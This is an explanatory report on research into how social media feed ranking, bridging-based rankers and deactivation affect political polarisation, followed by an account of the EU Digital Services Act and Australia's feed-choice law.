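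The size of that last effect is doubtful because its interval runs from 2.6 to 15.5 points and the estimate comes from the minority of participants who installed a browser extension. In the larger group whose follow lists the researchers could see, switching to the ranked feed raised the share of people following any conservative account by only 3.7 points. The researchers also did not randomly assign people to follow activists, so the experiment cannot show that the new accounts caused the change in opinion.

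Existing differences between the two groups may also explain the asymmetry. People who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, more educated and more likely to use X for news. The asymmetry remained when the researchers reweighted the groups to match on such traits, but they could not adjust for traits they had not measured, such as how much people like to control what they see. Chance is a less likely explanation. If turning ranking off had the opposite effect of turning it on, it would have moved the combined index by −0.12. The estimate was +0.02, and it came from three times as many people.

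### Changing one kind of post

Switching a whole feed changes many things at once. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed only the position or number of hostile political posts. Their browser extension sent each participant's X feed to a server, where a language model checked political posts for eight features, such as partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of participants' feeds.

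The experiment ran for ten days in summer 2024, and the extension left the feed unaltered for the first three. In one trial, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed. In the other, it inserted hostile posts that agreed with the participant's politics, taken from other participants' feeds. Each trial had its own control group. The 1,256 people who finished rated the opposing party on a feeling thermometer, in occasional surveys within the feed and again the day after the experiment.

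| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 727 | 529 |
| Change in exposure to hostile posts | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party, next day | +2.11 degrees (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 degrees (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Warmth towards the other party, in the feed | +3.24 degrees (1.21 to 5.27) | −2.56 degrees (−4.53 to −0.59) |

The brackets give 95 per cent confidence intervals. Both next-day intervals come close to zero, so either trial alone would be modest evidence. Together they are more convincing, because opposite treatments moved people in opposite directions. Nearly three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, which makes it less likely that they were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

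The two effects are similar in size, which is odd because one trial removed an average of 85 hostile posts a day and the other added 11. The added posts may have had more influence because they agreed with the reader, or the true effects may differ and the intervals may be too wide to show it.

Piccardi and colleagues compare the size of their effects to about three years of change in American partisan feeling. They did not survey people again later, so the study does not show how long the effects last. The effects on anger and sadness appeared only when measured in the feed, not in the survey afterwards. The sample was limited to Democrats and Republicans who used X on a computer and whose feeds were at least 5 per cent political.

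Removing unreliable sources had no comparable effect. *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) describes another trial from the Meta project, which tested feeds without posts from sources that repeatedly published misinformation. UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), a commentary by misinformation researcher Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, describes the results. Half of nearly 16,000 participants had the altered feed for three months, which cut their exposure to these sources by about 70 per cent. None of ten outcomes, including polarisation and belief in false claims, changed on either platform.

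The change amounted to about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day. Twenty-three per cent of American Facebook accounts received nearly 80 per cent of the material. The trial found no effect among the heaviest consumers either, but its estimates for them were less precise. Rizoiu adds that a source counted as untrustworthy only after fact-checkers had caught it twice, so misleading posts from other sources stayed in the feed.

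Hostile posts may also affect what people believe about each other. William Brady and colleagues compared ranking rules on the social network Bluesky during the 2024 election. According to Northwestern University's *Researchers found that 'diversifying' social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026), engagement-based ranking amplified toxic political posts and emotional, moralised posts about opposing groups. Brady and colleagues argue that this distorts people's sense of how others normally discuss politics. Their study begins to test how much ranking itself contributes to false polarisation, which earlier surveys had not done.

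### Why the results can all be right

The treatments differed in ways that could produce different results. On Facebook, the chronological feed reduced incivility but increased material from untrustworthy sources, and these changes may have partly offset each other. Demoting like-minded sources changed whose posts people saw, but most of those posts were not political. Piccardi and colleagues selected posts for their hostility, which is much closer to what measures of affective polarisation capture.

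Sample size does not explain the difference. Three years of growth at 0.021 standard deviations a year is about 0.06, twice the largest effect compatible with the chronological-feed trial. This conversion is rough, but it suggests the Facebook trial would have detected an effect as large as the one Piccardi and colleagues found.

The experiments also differed in the outcomes they measured. In the switching experiment on X, Gauthier and colleagues found changes in opinions about current events, on which many people have no firm view, but none in affective polarisation. The switching experiment on Facebook also found no change in affective polarisation. A polarisation score can miss a shift in which both parties move the same way. If every Democrat and every Republican moves one point to the right, opinion has changed but the gap between the parties has not. This explains only part of the difference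 in results, because the shift on X seems to have been concentrated on one side.

X is also a more political platform. About half of the posts that Gauthier and colleagues collected were political, compared with 6.9 per cent for the median Facebook user, although the two studies used different classifiers. X's ranking also favoured conservative posts in 2023, whereas a ranking that amplified both sides equally might change individuals' attitudes without shifting the average.

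Prior exposure to a ranked feed matters more for some treatments than others. Piccardi's participants already used X's ranked feed, yet their feelings changed within a week. The treatment demoted hostile posts from everyone, including accounts they followed, whereas a chronological feed shows whatever those accounts post. People who have used a ranked feed for years may therefore keep the same attitudes when ranking is removed but still change them when the feed's content changes.

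### What a trial of individuals leaves out

These trials share a limit of A/B tests, because they changed the feeds of a few people while nearly everyone else's stayed the same. To see what that omits, suppose Facebook gave everyone a chronological feed. Let Y(own feed, others' feeds, supply) be the average level of some attitude, such as dislike of the other party. R stands for ranked and C for chronological. The old supply is what publishers make while feeds are ranked, and the new supply is what they make once they have adapted to the change. Then:

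direct effect = Y(C, R, old) − Y(R, R, old)

spillover between users = Y(C, C, old) − Y(C, R, old)

effect of changed supply = Y(C, C, new) − Y(C, C, old)

When the three lines are added, the middle terms cancel, which leaves:

total effect = Y(C, C, new) − Y(R, R, old) = direct effect + spillover + changed supply

A trial that randomises individuals estimates almost only the direct effect of changing a person's own feed. The 23,000 Facebook participants were about one in 10,000 of the platform's 231 million monthly adult users in the United States. If they were scattered at random, someone with 300 friends would have had 0.03 friends in the trial on average. The other friends still had ranked feeds, which influenced what they reshared and talked about, and the change was too small for any publisher to notice.

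The omitted terms could be large, but they need not be. Suppose that each person's attitude changes by the direct effect D plus a fraction m of the average change among their contacts. If everyone changes by the same amount T, then T = D + mT, so:

T = D ÷ (1 − m)

The total effect is twice the direct effect if people take on half of their contacts' change, and ten times the direct effect if they take on nine-tenths. The largest direct effect consistent with the chronological-feed trial is 0.03 standard deviations, which would give totals of 0.06 and 0.3. American affective polarisation grew by about 0.9 standard deviations between 1978 and 2020, so even the larger total would account for only about a third of the growth. The best estimate of the direct effect was close to zero, which would make the total close to zero as well.

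Feeds could also affect political attitudes by changing the supply of political content, even if they have no direct effect on their users. If ranking rewards a party for harsher attacks, people who never open Facebook may hear those attacks on television. A trial that found no change in participants' attitudes would not be evidence against this effect. But the evidence that supply has changed this much is weak, as the earlier figures on parties' posts suggest.

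The effects these experiments leave out could also work against the direct effect. A chronological feed rewards frequent posting, so if everyone had one, publishers might fill it with low-effort posts. The trial on X, like those on Facebook, cannot measure the effect of people adapting to ranking, because most X users already had the ranked feed and both groups saw posts from people who had adapted to it.

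### Leaving the platform altogether

If the accounts people follow maintain their opinions even after ranking is removed, leaving the platform should have more effect than switching feeds, because people also stop seeing those accounts. Allcott and colleagues studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 election. They paid 27 per cent of them $150 each to deactivate their accounts for six weeks, and the rest $25 each to deactivate for one week. The comparison therefore covers the remaining five weeks, when the first group's daily use was about 83 per cent lower than the second group's.

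Affective polarisation fell by 0.031 standard deviations among people who left Facebook and by 0.030 among those who left Instagram. Neither result was significant once the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested. They could rule out effects on issue opinions larger than 0.04 in either direction. So even removing nearly everything people saw on Facebook had at most a small effect on polarisation within five weeks. This is some evidence against the idea that followed accounts masked a large effect in the Meta trials, unless opinions take much longer to fade.

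Leaving Facebook did change other outcomes. People who left knew less about recent news, by about 0.1 standard deviations, and took part less in politics, mainly because they posted less about it and signed fewer petitions online. They also seemed slightly less likely to vote for Trump, equivalent to 1.3 per cent of his voters switching to Joe Biden, but this effect narrowly missed the researchers' threshold for significance. Gauthier and colleagues note that its direction matches their own results. This is weak support for those results, because the Facebook estimate is uncertain and concerns a different platform with a different ranking.

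An earlier deactivation study, before the 2018 midterm elections, found that polarisation on issues fell by a statistically significant 0.10 standard deviations and affective polarisation by a statistically insignificant 0.06. Allcott and colleagues suggest that the later results may differ because people already hear so much about politics from other sources during a presidential campaign, or because the two studies asked about issues that respond differently.

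Deactivation studies cannot isolate the effect of ranking, because people who leave Facebook also lose their groups, their friends' news and the advertisements. Participants who left also spent about ten more minutes a day on Instagram and other social media, presumably much of it in ranked feeds. Their friends stayed on Facebook, and politicians and newspapers kept working for an audience that used it. Allcott and colleagues warn that the effects on how people get information and what the media cover could be broader if many people left at once.

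## Other ranking rules, user choice and legal duties

Deleting an account also cuts people off from family photographs and club announcements, so many would rather have a better feed than no feed. A company can adopt a different ranking rule, a user can switch to a different feed, and a parliament can require companies to offer that choice. One person's switch changes only what that person sees, but a new rule for everyone also changes what publishers gain from a hostile post.

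### Ranking by approval on both sides

Engagement-based ranking usually places a post high in someone's feed if similar users liked it, regardless of what others thought of it. Bridging-based ranking favours items that people on different sides of a divide value. *Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) describes the aim as more understanding and trust between groups that will still disagree.

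A designer first chooses the divide, say between supporters of two parties, the Reds and the Blues, and assigns users to a side from what they say or whom they follow. The software then estimates what share of each side approves of a post. Finally it combines the two figures so that enthusiasm on one side cannot make up for dislike on the other. The simplest formula takes the lower figure:

bridging score = the smaller of (Red approval, Blue approval)

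| Post | Red approval | Blue approval | Average | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on the Blue leader | 95% | 25% | 60% | 25% |
| What a flood-defence plan would cost | 60% | 54% | 57% | 54% |
| Attack on the Red leader | 20% | 90% | 55% | 20% |
| Photograph of a sunset | 48% | 50% | 49% | 48% |

The attack on the Blue leader has the highest average approval, so it would come first in a feed ranked by general popularity. The bridging rule drops it to third and puts the flood-defence post first, because more than half of each side approves of that post. In a personalised feed, Reds would probably see the attack on the Blue leader first, and Blues would see the other attack. Under the bridging rule both would see the same post first, so the rule might reduce fragmentation as well as hostility. The rule also protects the smaller side. If three-quarters of users were Reds, average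 approval of the attack on the Blue leader would rise to 77.5 per cent, but its bridging score would stay at 25.

Few companies would rank by this score alone. Suppose the attack has an engagement score of 0.6 and the flood-defence post 0.3, and the final score gives bridging a weight of *w* and engagement a weight of 1 − *w*. The attack then scores 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.25*w* and the flood-defence post 0.3(1 − *w*) + 0.54*w*, so the flood-defence post ranks higher only if *w* is above about 0.51. A company that gave bridging a weight of 0.1 could truthfully say it had adopted bridging, but would reorder only posts with nearly equal engagement. Ovadya and Thorburn accept that more weight on bridging means less on engagement, but leave open how much the two conflict.

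Some tools already work in a similar way, though they don't have to fill a whole feed. Polis, an open-source discussion tool that has informed digital policy in Taiwan, groups participants by how they vote on each other's comments and shows how much support each comment has in each group. X's Community Notes, which lets users write corrections to posts, publishes a note only if raters who have usually disagreed in the past agree that it is helpful.

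### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankers for six months, about twice as long as the Meta trials. The team chose three from a competition with the help of expert judges and added two of its own, which Google's Jigsaw unit partly funded.

Participants used Facebook, X and the discussion site Reddit on a desktop computer. Before a platform displayed its top 30 to 50 items, a browser extension intercepted them, sent them to a server, and reordered, removed or added posts. The trial ran from September 2024 to February 2025, before and after the US presidential election. The analysis covers 9,386 people, whom the researchers had randomly assigned to one of the five rankers or to a control group with unaltered feeds. Each participant had the same ranker on all three platforms.

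| Ranker | What it did | Change in affective polarisation (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that software rated as compassionate, curious or well reasoned | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, attacks on identity and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals side with typically conservative views, or the reverse | Not significant |
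| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both average Republicans and average Democrats to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted stories on the user's topics from 95 credible outlets with varied politics, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 |

The researchers had decided in advance to pool the results from the five rankers. Together, the rankers reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The index combines feeling-thermometer ratings with people's comfort with having friends from the other party. The gap between participants' ratings of their own party and the other party shrank by 1.5 degrees, because they became warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own. Stray and colleagues compare this with the 2.1 degrees in Piccardi's trial on X. But that figure is for warmth towards the other party alone,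 and the same change here must be smaller than 1.5 degrees.

Active time fell by 0.37 minutes (22 seconds) a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes (12 seconds) on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 minutes (19 seconds) on X. If X had tuned its feed to maximise viewing, one would expect any interference to reduce it, so the rise on X is the more interesting result. Diverse Approval was the exception, reducing time on X and having no significant effect on the other two platforms. The paper's subtitle, which refers to less polarisation "without Sacrificing Engagement", describes the results on X more accurately than those on Facebook or Reddit.

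Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. Most of the decline came from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, which replaced or diluted posts that people may have valued. The ranker that promoted bridging posts and demoted toxic ones did not make experiences significantly worse, so it performed best overall of the five.

The other seven of the ten main outcomes did not change significantly, including empathy between the parties, support for partisan violence and mental health. Knowledge of the news was also among the seven, and it did not improve even among people who received extra news. On a separate measure, general trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100.

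The polarisation result is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, which is modest evidence when a study has ten main outcomes. If none of the ten had really changed and they were independent, at least one would still pass that threshold about 40 per cent of the time. The estimates for all five rankers were in the same direction, but this is weaker evidence than five independent results would be, because the researchers compared each ranker with the same control group. If that group had become more hostile by chance, all five rankers would have looked effective.

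The trial also only partly tests bridging as described in the Reds and Blues example, because no ranker counted real approval from both parties. Diverse Approval came closest by using a language model to estimate that approval, and its effect was not significant on its own. The rankers with significant effects demoted toxic posts or added news. The ranker that promoted constructive posts without demoting toxic ones had no significant effect, though it did not differ significantly from the version that did both.

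### Whether so small an effect matters

Many people dropped out. Of the 17,095 who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and completed at least one survey. The sign-up survey drew 16,823 responses, the pre-election survey 5,700, and the final survey, before the January inauguration, 3,739. Stray and colleagues found no difference in dropout between the groups and no significant difference between the people who left and those who stayed, so dropout is less likely to have created the effect. But these comparisons do not show how the rankers would have affected people who remove an unfamiliar extension within days. Also, 62 per cent of the sample were Democrats or leaned Democratic.

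The extension could not change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, so the trial probably understates the effect the same rankers would have if a platform adopted them. Suppose participants did a quarter of their viewing on a computer and the effect is proportional to the share of posts altered, which nobody has tested. Changing the whole feed would then reduce polarisation by about 0.11 standard deviations, or roughly five years of growth in American polarisation at the rate cited earlier.

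The measured effect looks larger or smaller depending on how it is converted into years of change. Stray and colleagues divide 1.5 degrees by an average rise of 0.6 degrees a year and get 2.5 years. Dividing the index's 0.027 standard deviations by the 0.021 a year that Allcott and colleagues cite gives about 15 months.

A small average shift can affect many people. If hostility follows a bell curve and 5 per cent of people are above some dangerous level, lowering everyone's score by 0.027 standard deviations would reduce that share to about 4.7 per cent. Among Facebook's 231 million monthly adult users in the United States, roughly 600,000 fewer people would be above that level. However, the trial found no change in support for partisan violence, so there is no direct evidence that hostility changed among the most hostile people.

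Other methods of reducing polarisation have larger effects at first. Stray and colleagues cite a review that found an average improvement of 5.4 degrees, but most of the methods were single sessions whose lasting effect is doubtful, and somebody has to deliver each one. A ranking change reaches every user and can run for years. The researchers think the effect they measured is stable, because users usually take about three months to adjust to a new algorithm.

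They also expect a platform-wide change to have a larger effect than their trial, since users who became less hostile would share fewer hostile posts and creators would adapt to what the new ranking rewards. This could help, but the evidence that publishers respond closely to ranking is mixed, and some would learn to score well without changing their message. For example, a party's social media manager could raise a post's curiosity score by rephrasing an insult as a thoughtful question.

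### Who chooses the divide

A bridging rule reduces conflict only along the divide it measures. Suppose a tenth of the Reds and a tenth of the Blues belong to an ethnic minority, and someone posts an insult about that minority. If none of its members approve but 60 per cent of everyone else does, the insult gets 54 per cent approval on each side, which gives it the same bridging score as the flood-defence post. Software can infer the divide from past votes, as Polis and Community Notes do. The designer then doesn't have to name the groups, but the software tends to find the divide that explains the most votes, which may again be the one between Reds and Blues.

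Bridging may also favour bland posts. In the table, the sunset ranks second, above both attacks, because few people mind it. A feed of sunsets would be peaceful, but its users would learn nothing from it about the flood defences. Diverse Approval partly addressed this by replacing political posts only with other political posts. Among those posts, though, the rule would still rank a statement that nobody could object to above one that takes a position.

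The rule may favour the status quo for a related reason. Demands to extend the vote or end a war have often begun on one side. Suppose 90 per cent of Blues and 20 per cent of Reds approve of such a demand. The rule ranks it last, alongside the attack on the Red leader, until more Reds approve. This makes it harder for campaigners to reach the Reds they need to persuade, while defenders of existing arrangements have less need of attention.

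Ovadya and Thorburn reply that bridging is "not about eliminating conflict or creating homogeneity", and that it should make conflict more constructive without changing the substance of the dispute. This answers the objection to bridging's aim but not the objection to its formula, because approval from both sides mostly measures agreement. A Red who reads a fair, well-argued Blue post and still disagrees may respect it without clicking "like", and the software then has no record of that respect. A button for "I disagree, but this is fair" would come closer to measuring what bridging is supposed to reward, so fixing the problem depends on the interface as well as the ranking.

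Judging a post's tone, as the two Jigsaw-based rankers did, avoids some of this, because a radical proposal can be compassionate and carefully reasoned. But demoting moral outrage puts people with good reason for outrage at a disadvantage, and the classifier's developers decide what counts as outrage.

### Leaving the choice to users

If users choose their own feeds, nobody has to settle these disputes for them. The controls for doing so range from a switch between ranked and chronological posts to sliders that set how much each value counts. The social network Bluesky lets anyone build a feed that others can adopt, so users can choose between competing ranking rules.

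According to YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, 46 per cent of Americans prefer chronological feeds and 26 per cent prefer algorithmic ones. The heaviest users prefer algorithmic feeds, by 44 per cent to 38. In late August, Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026) discussed what appears to be the same survey and suggested that frequent users adapt to the algorithm and learn to like it. Enjoying a ranked feed could also lead people to scroll more. Sky TG24 adds that the preference for chronological order is strongly linked to age, which could explain part of the difference if heavy users differ in age from everyone else.

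Fewer people act on the preference than express it. X opens on its ranked feed, and 24 per cent of the active American users whom Gauthier and colleagues recruited in 2023 had been using the chronological one. The comparison is rough because X's users are not typical Americans and the figures are three years apart. The rate of switching is still high compared with other defaults. In a 2001 study of an American company's pension plan, Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea found that 86 per cent of new employees took part if the company enrolled them automatically, against 49 per cent if they had to sign up, even though they had far more at stake than people choosing the order of posts in a feed.

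Hutchinson (2026), in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*, reports that Meta and other companies have repeatedly objected that users claim to prefer a feed without an algorithm but engage less when they get one. He asks whether less engagement would be such a bad thing. If part of the lost time is impulsive scrolling, as in Kleinberg's model of a user with two selves, the drop in engagement could be the benefit.

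One user's switch does little to change what publishers make. Take the earlier example of two parties that share 200 views, where attacking gains a party 20 views and costs it goodwill worth ten. If hostile posts have an advantage only in ranked feeds, the gain shrinks in proportion to the viewing that moves to chronological ones:

| Share of viewing in chronological feeds | Views gained by attacking | Does attacking still pay? |
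|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | Yes |
| 24% | 15 | Yes |
| 46% | 11 | Barely |
| 64% | 7 | No |

In this example the parties keep attacking until half of all viewing has moved off the ranked feed. The last row assumes that everyone in YouGov's survey who expressed a preference got the feed they preferred, which gives 64 per cent (46 out of 72). Because the table measures shares of viewing, this also assumes that everyone looks at the same number of posts. If those who prefer the ranked feed look at three times as many posts as the rest, the 64 per cent do only 37 per cent of the viewing, and parties still gain by attacking. Letting users switch feeds may therefore protect those who do so without changing the supply of posts. A chronological default could move most of the viewing at once, but it would also reward parties for posting more often and, as on Facebook, let in more material from untrustworthy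 sources. Feeds built from stated preferences could instead exclude posts from the side a user opposes.

### What European law requires

Article 27 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to state the main parameters of their recommenders in plain language in their terms and conditions, and to explain why some count for more than others. If a platform offers several versions of a feed, it must let users switch between them easily from the feed itself. Article 38 requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to predict a person's interests or behaviour.

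A feed without profiling does not have to be chronological. TikTok's version, introduced in 2023, shows videos that are popular locally and around the world. Such a feed still rewards engagement, but it uses everyone's engagement instead of the individual's. It might also favour centrist articles, as the shared list did in the experiment by D'Ignazi and colleagues. The effects of Article 38 therefore depend on which alternative a company builds.

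Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess, at least once a year, the systemic risks that arise from their design, including their recommenders. These risks include harm to fundamental rights, public health, users' mental well-being, elections and "civic discourse". Under Article 35, platforms must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures, which can include testing and changing the recommender. The European Commission, which supervises these platforms, can fine them up to 6 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover.

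The Commission issued its first fine under the Act in December 2025, when it ordered X to pay €120 million for misleading verification badges, a deficient archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers' access to data. None of these breaches required the Commission to prove that a ranking had affected anyone. In January 2026 the Commission widened an existing investigation of X to cover the risks of its recommender, including the move to a model based on Grok. In February it reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's design was addictive, citing endless scroll, autoplay, notifications and its highly personalised recommender. The TikTok case concerns first-order effects and harms to individual users.

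In December 2024, after Romania's constitutional court had annulled the first round of a presidential election, the European Commission opened proceedings against TikTok over how it managed risks to elections, including manipulation of its recommender. Investigators can document coordinated accounts and the reach of their videos, but it is much harder to estimate how many votes the videos changed.

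Private organisations can also sue under the Act. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ruled in favour of Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, which had complained that Facebook and Instagram did not respect users' choice of a feed without profiling. The apps went back to the profiled feed when a user reopened them or visited another section, so users had to repeat their choice each time to avoid the default. The court ordered Meta to keep users' choice in place, and Meta said it would appeal.

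### Australia's feed switch

Australia's draft law would require platforms to notify new and existing users and let them choose between a default feed that includes personalised recommendations and one that shows only the friends and creators they follow, according to *My feed, My Way* (2026), the Prime Minister of Australia's press release launching the draft on 8 September. This is weaker than a chronological default, which is how news reports have often described the plan. The choice is for people over 16, since Australia already bars younger children from social media.

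Rintoul reported in *Social media laws* that the Greens and many safety campaigners wanted the feed without an algorithm to be the default, so users would have to turn recommendations on. Pearlman (2026) reported in *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* that most experts also thought this would work better. A compulsory question is a middle option between the two defaults. It makes people decide once, so their preferences should count for more than under a buried setting. But the wording will influence their answers, and it matters a great deal which feed the platform gives to someone who closes the box without reading it.

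Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act on 25 November 2026, by 36 votes to 23 in the Senate and 97 to 43 in the House of Representatives (ABC News, *Australia passes online safety law*, 2026). It takes effect in a year. *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech* (Stan, 2026) describes the feed provision as a switch that platforms must offer and keep easy to find. To win the Greens' votes, the government agreed to let users sue platforms and raised the maximum fine from A$109 million to 5 per cent of global revenue. The Greens do not appear to have obtained the chronological default. Under the September draft, the communications minister would set the details of such tools in a separate legal instrument, which the Senate could reject. Angus Taylor, the opposition leader, has promised to repeal the law if his party wins the 2028 election.

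The law mainly targets harm to individuals. The legal researcher Michael Davis analysed the September draft for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026). He found that it protected children from harmful design features but adults only from listed kinds of seriously harmful material and conduct. He thought it unlikely to cover risks to democracy, elections or media freedom, which are central to the European law. Parliament amended the bill before passing it, but the published accounts of the amendments describe changes to penalties, lawsuits and complaints, none of which would extend the duty to such risks.

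Gauthier and colleagues suspected that the accounts people follow while using a ranked feed keep influencing them after they turn ranking off. If so, the option to turn ranking off will make more difference to a 16-year-old opening a first account than to someone who has used a ranked feed for ten years.

### Proving harm to a society

Critics say the Australian law threatens free speech. Taylor called it "a blank check for political censorship", and David Brat, the US ambassador, warned that vaguely defined harms and large fines would push platforms to censor lawful speech. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, had argued that the plan would give control to people, not the government. The objection is weak against a feed switch, which doesn't remove posts or favour any opinion, but stronger against a duty to protect people from harmful material. Davis expects that duty to encourage platforms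 to keep relying on takedowns, even though the original idea was to regulate systems instead of content.

A legal requirement to use bridging would make the problem more serious, because the state would be deciding which kinds of political speech deserve an audience. American courts could also strike it down. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's decisions about which posts to include and how to arrange them as protected expression, though it left open whether this applies to feeds that respond only to how users behave.

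Regulators also have to show that a risk exists. If the Commission had to prove that a ranking rule had polarised a country, it would face the same difficulties as researchers. It could order a company to introduce a new rule in 13 of the EU's 27 member states and compare them with the other 14 after two years. Suppose that, without the rule, changes in affective polarisation would vary between countries with a standard deviation of 0.1 on the scale used for individuals. The comparison would then have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of about 0.11, four times what Stray and colleagues found. An effect the size of theirs would usually go unnoticed, and posts that cross borders would make it even harder to detect.

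The Digital Services Act avoids some of this by regulating risk. Article 34 covers "actual or foreseeable" negative effects, so the Commission does not have to prove that harm occurred to act against a company that failed to assess or reduce a foreseeable risk. It can combine different kinds of evidence. An audit like the one on Twitter can show that a ranking promotes hostile posts, an experiment can estimate how those posts affect readers, and internal papers can show what the company knew. Facebook's 2019 memo about negative campaigning did little to show that European politics had changed, but it would have been strong evidence of foreseeability.

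The lower standard of proof has a drawback, because a regulator that cannot measure the harm cannot easily tell whether a remedy has reduced it. A company that has to lower the risk to civic discourse could test bridging rules for years or simply show people less political content, as Facebook chose to do from 2021 without any such duty. Showing less political content would lower the number of hostile posts in the company's next risk assessment, but it would also give people less political news.
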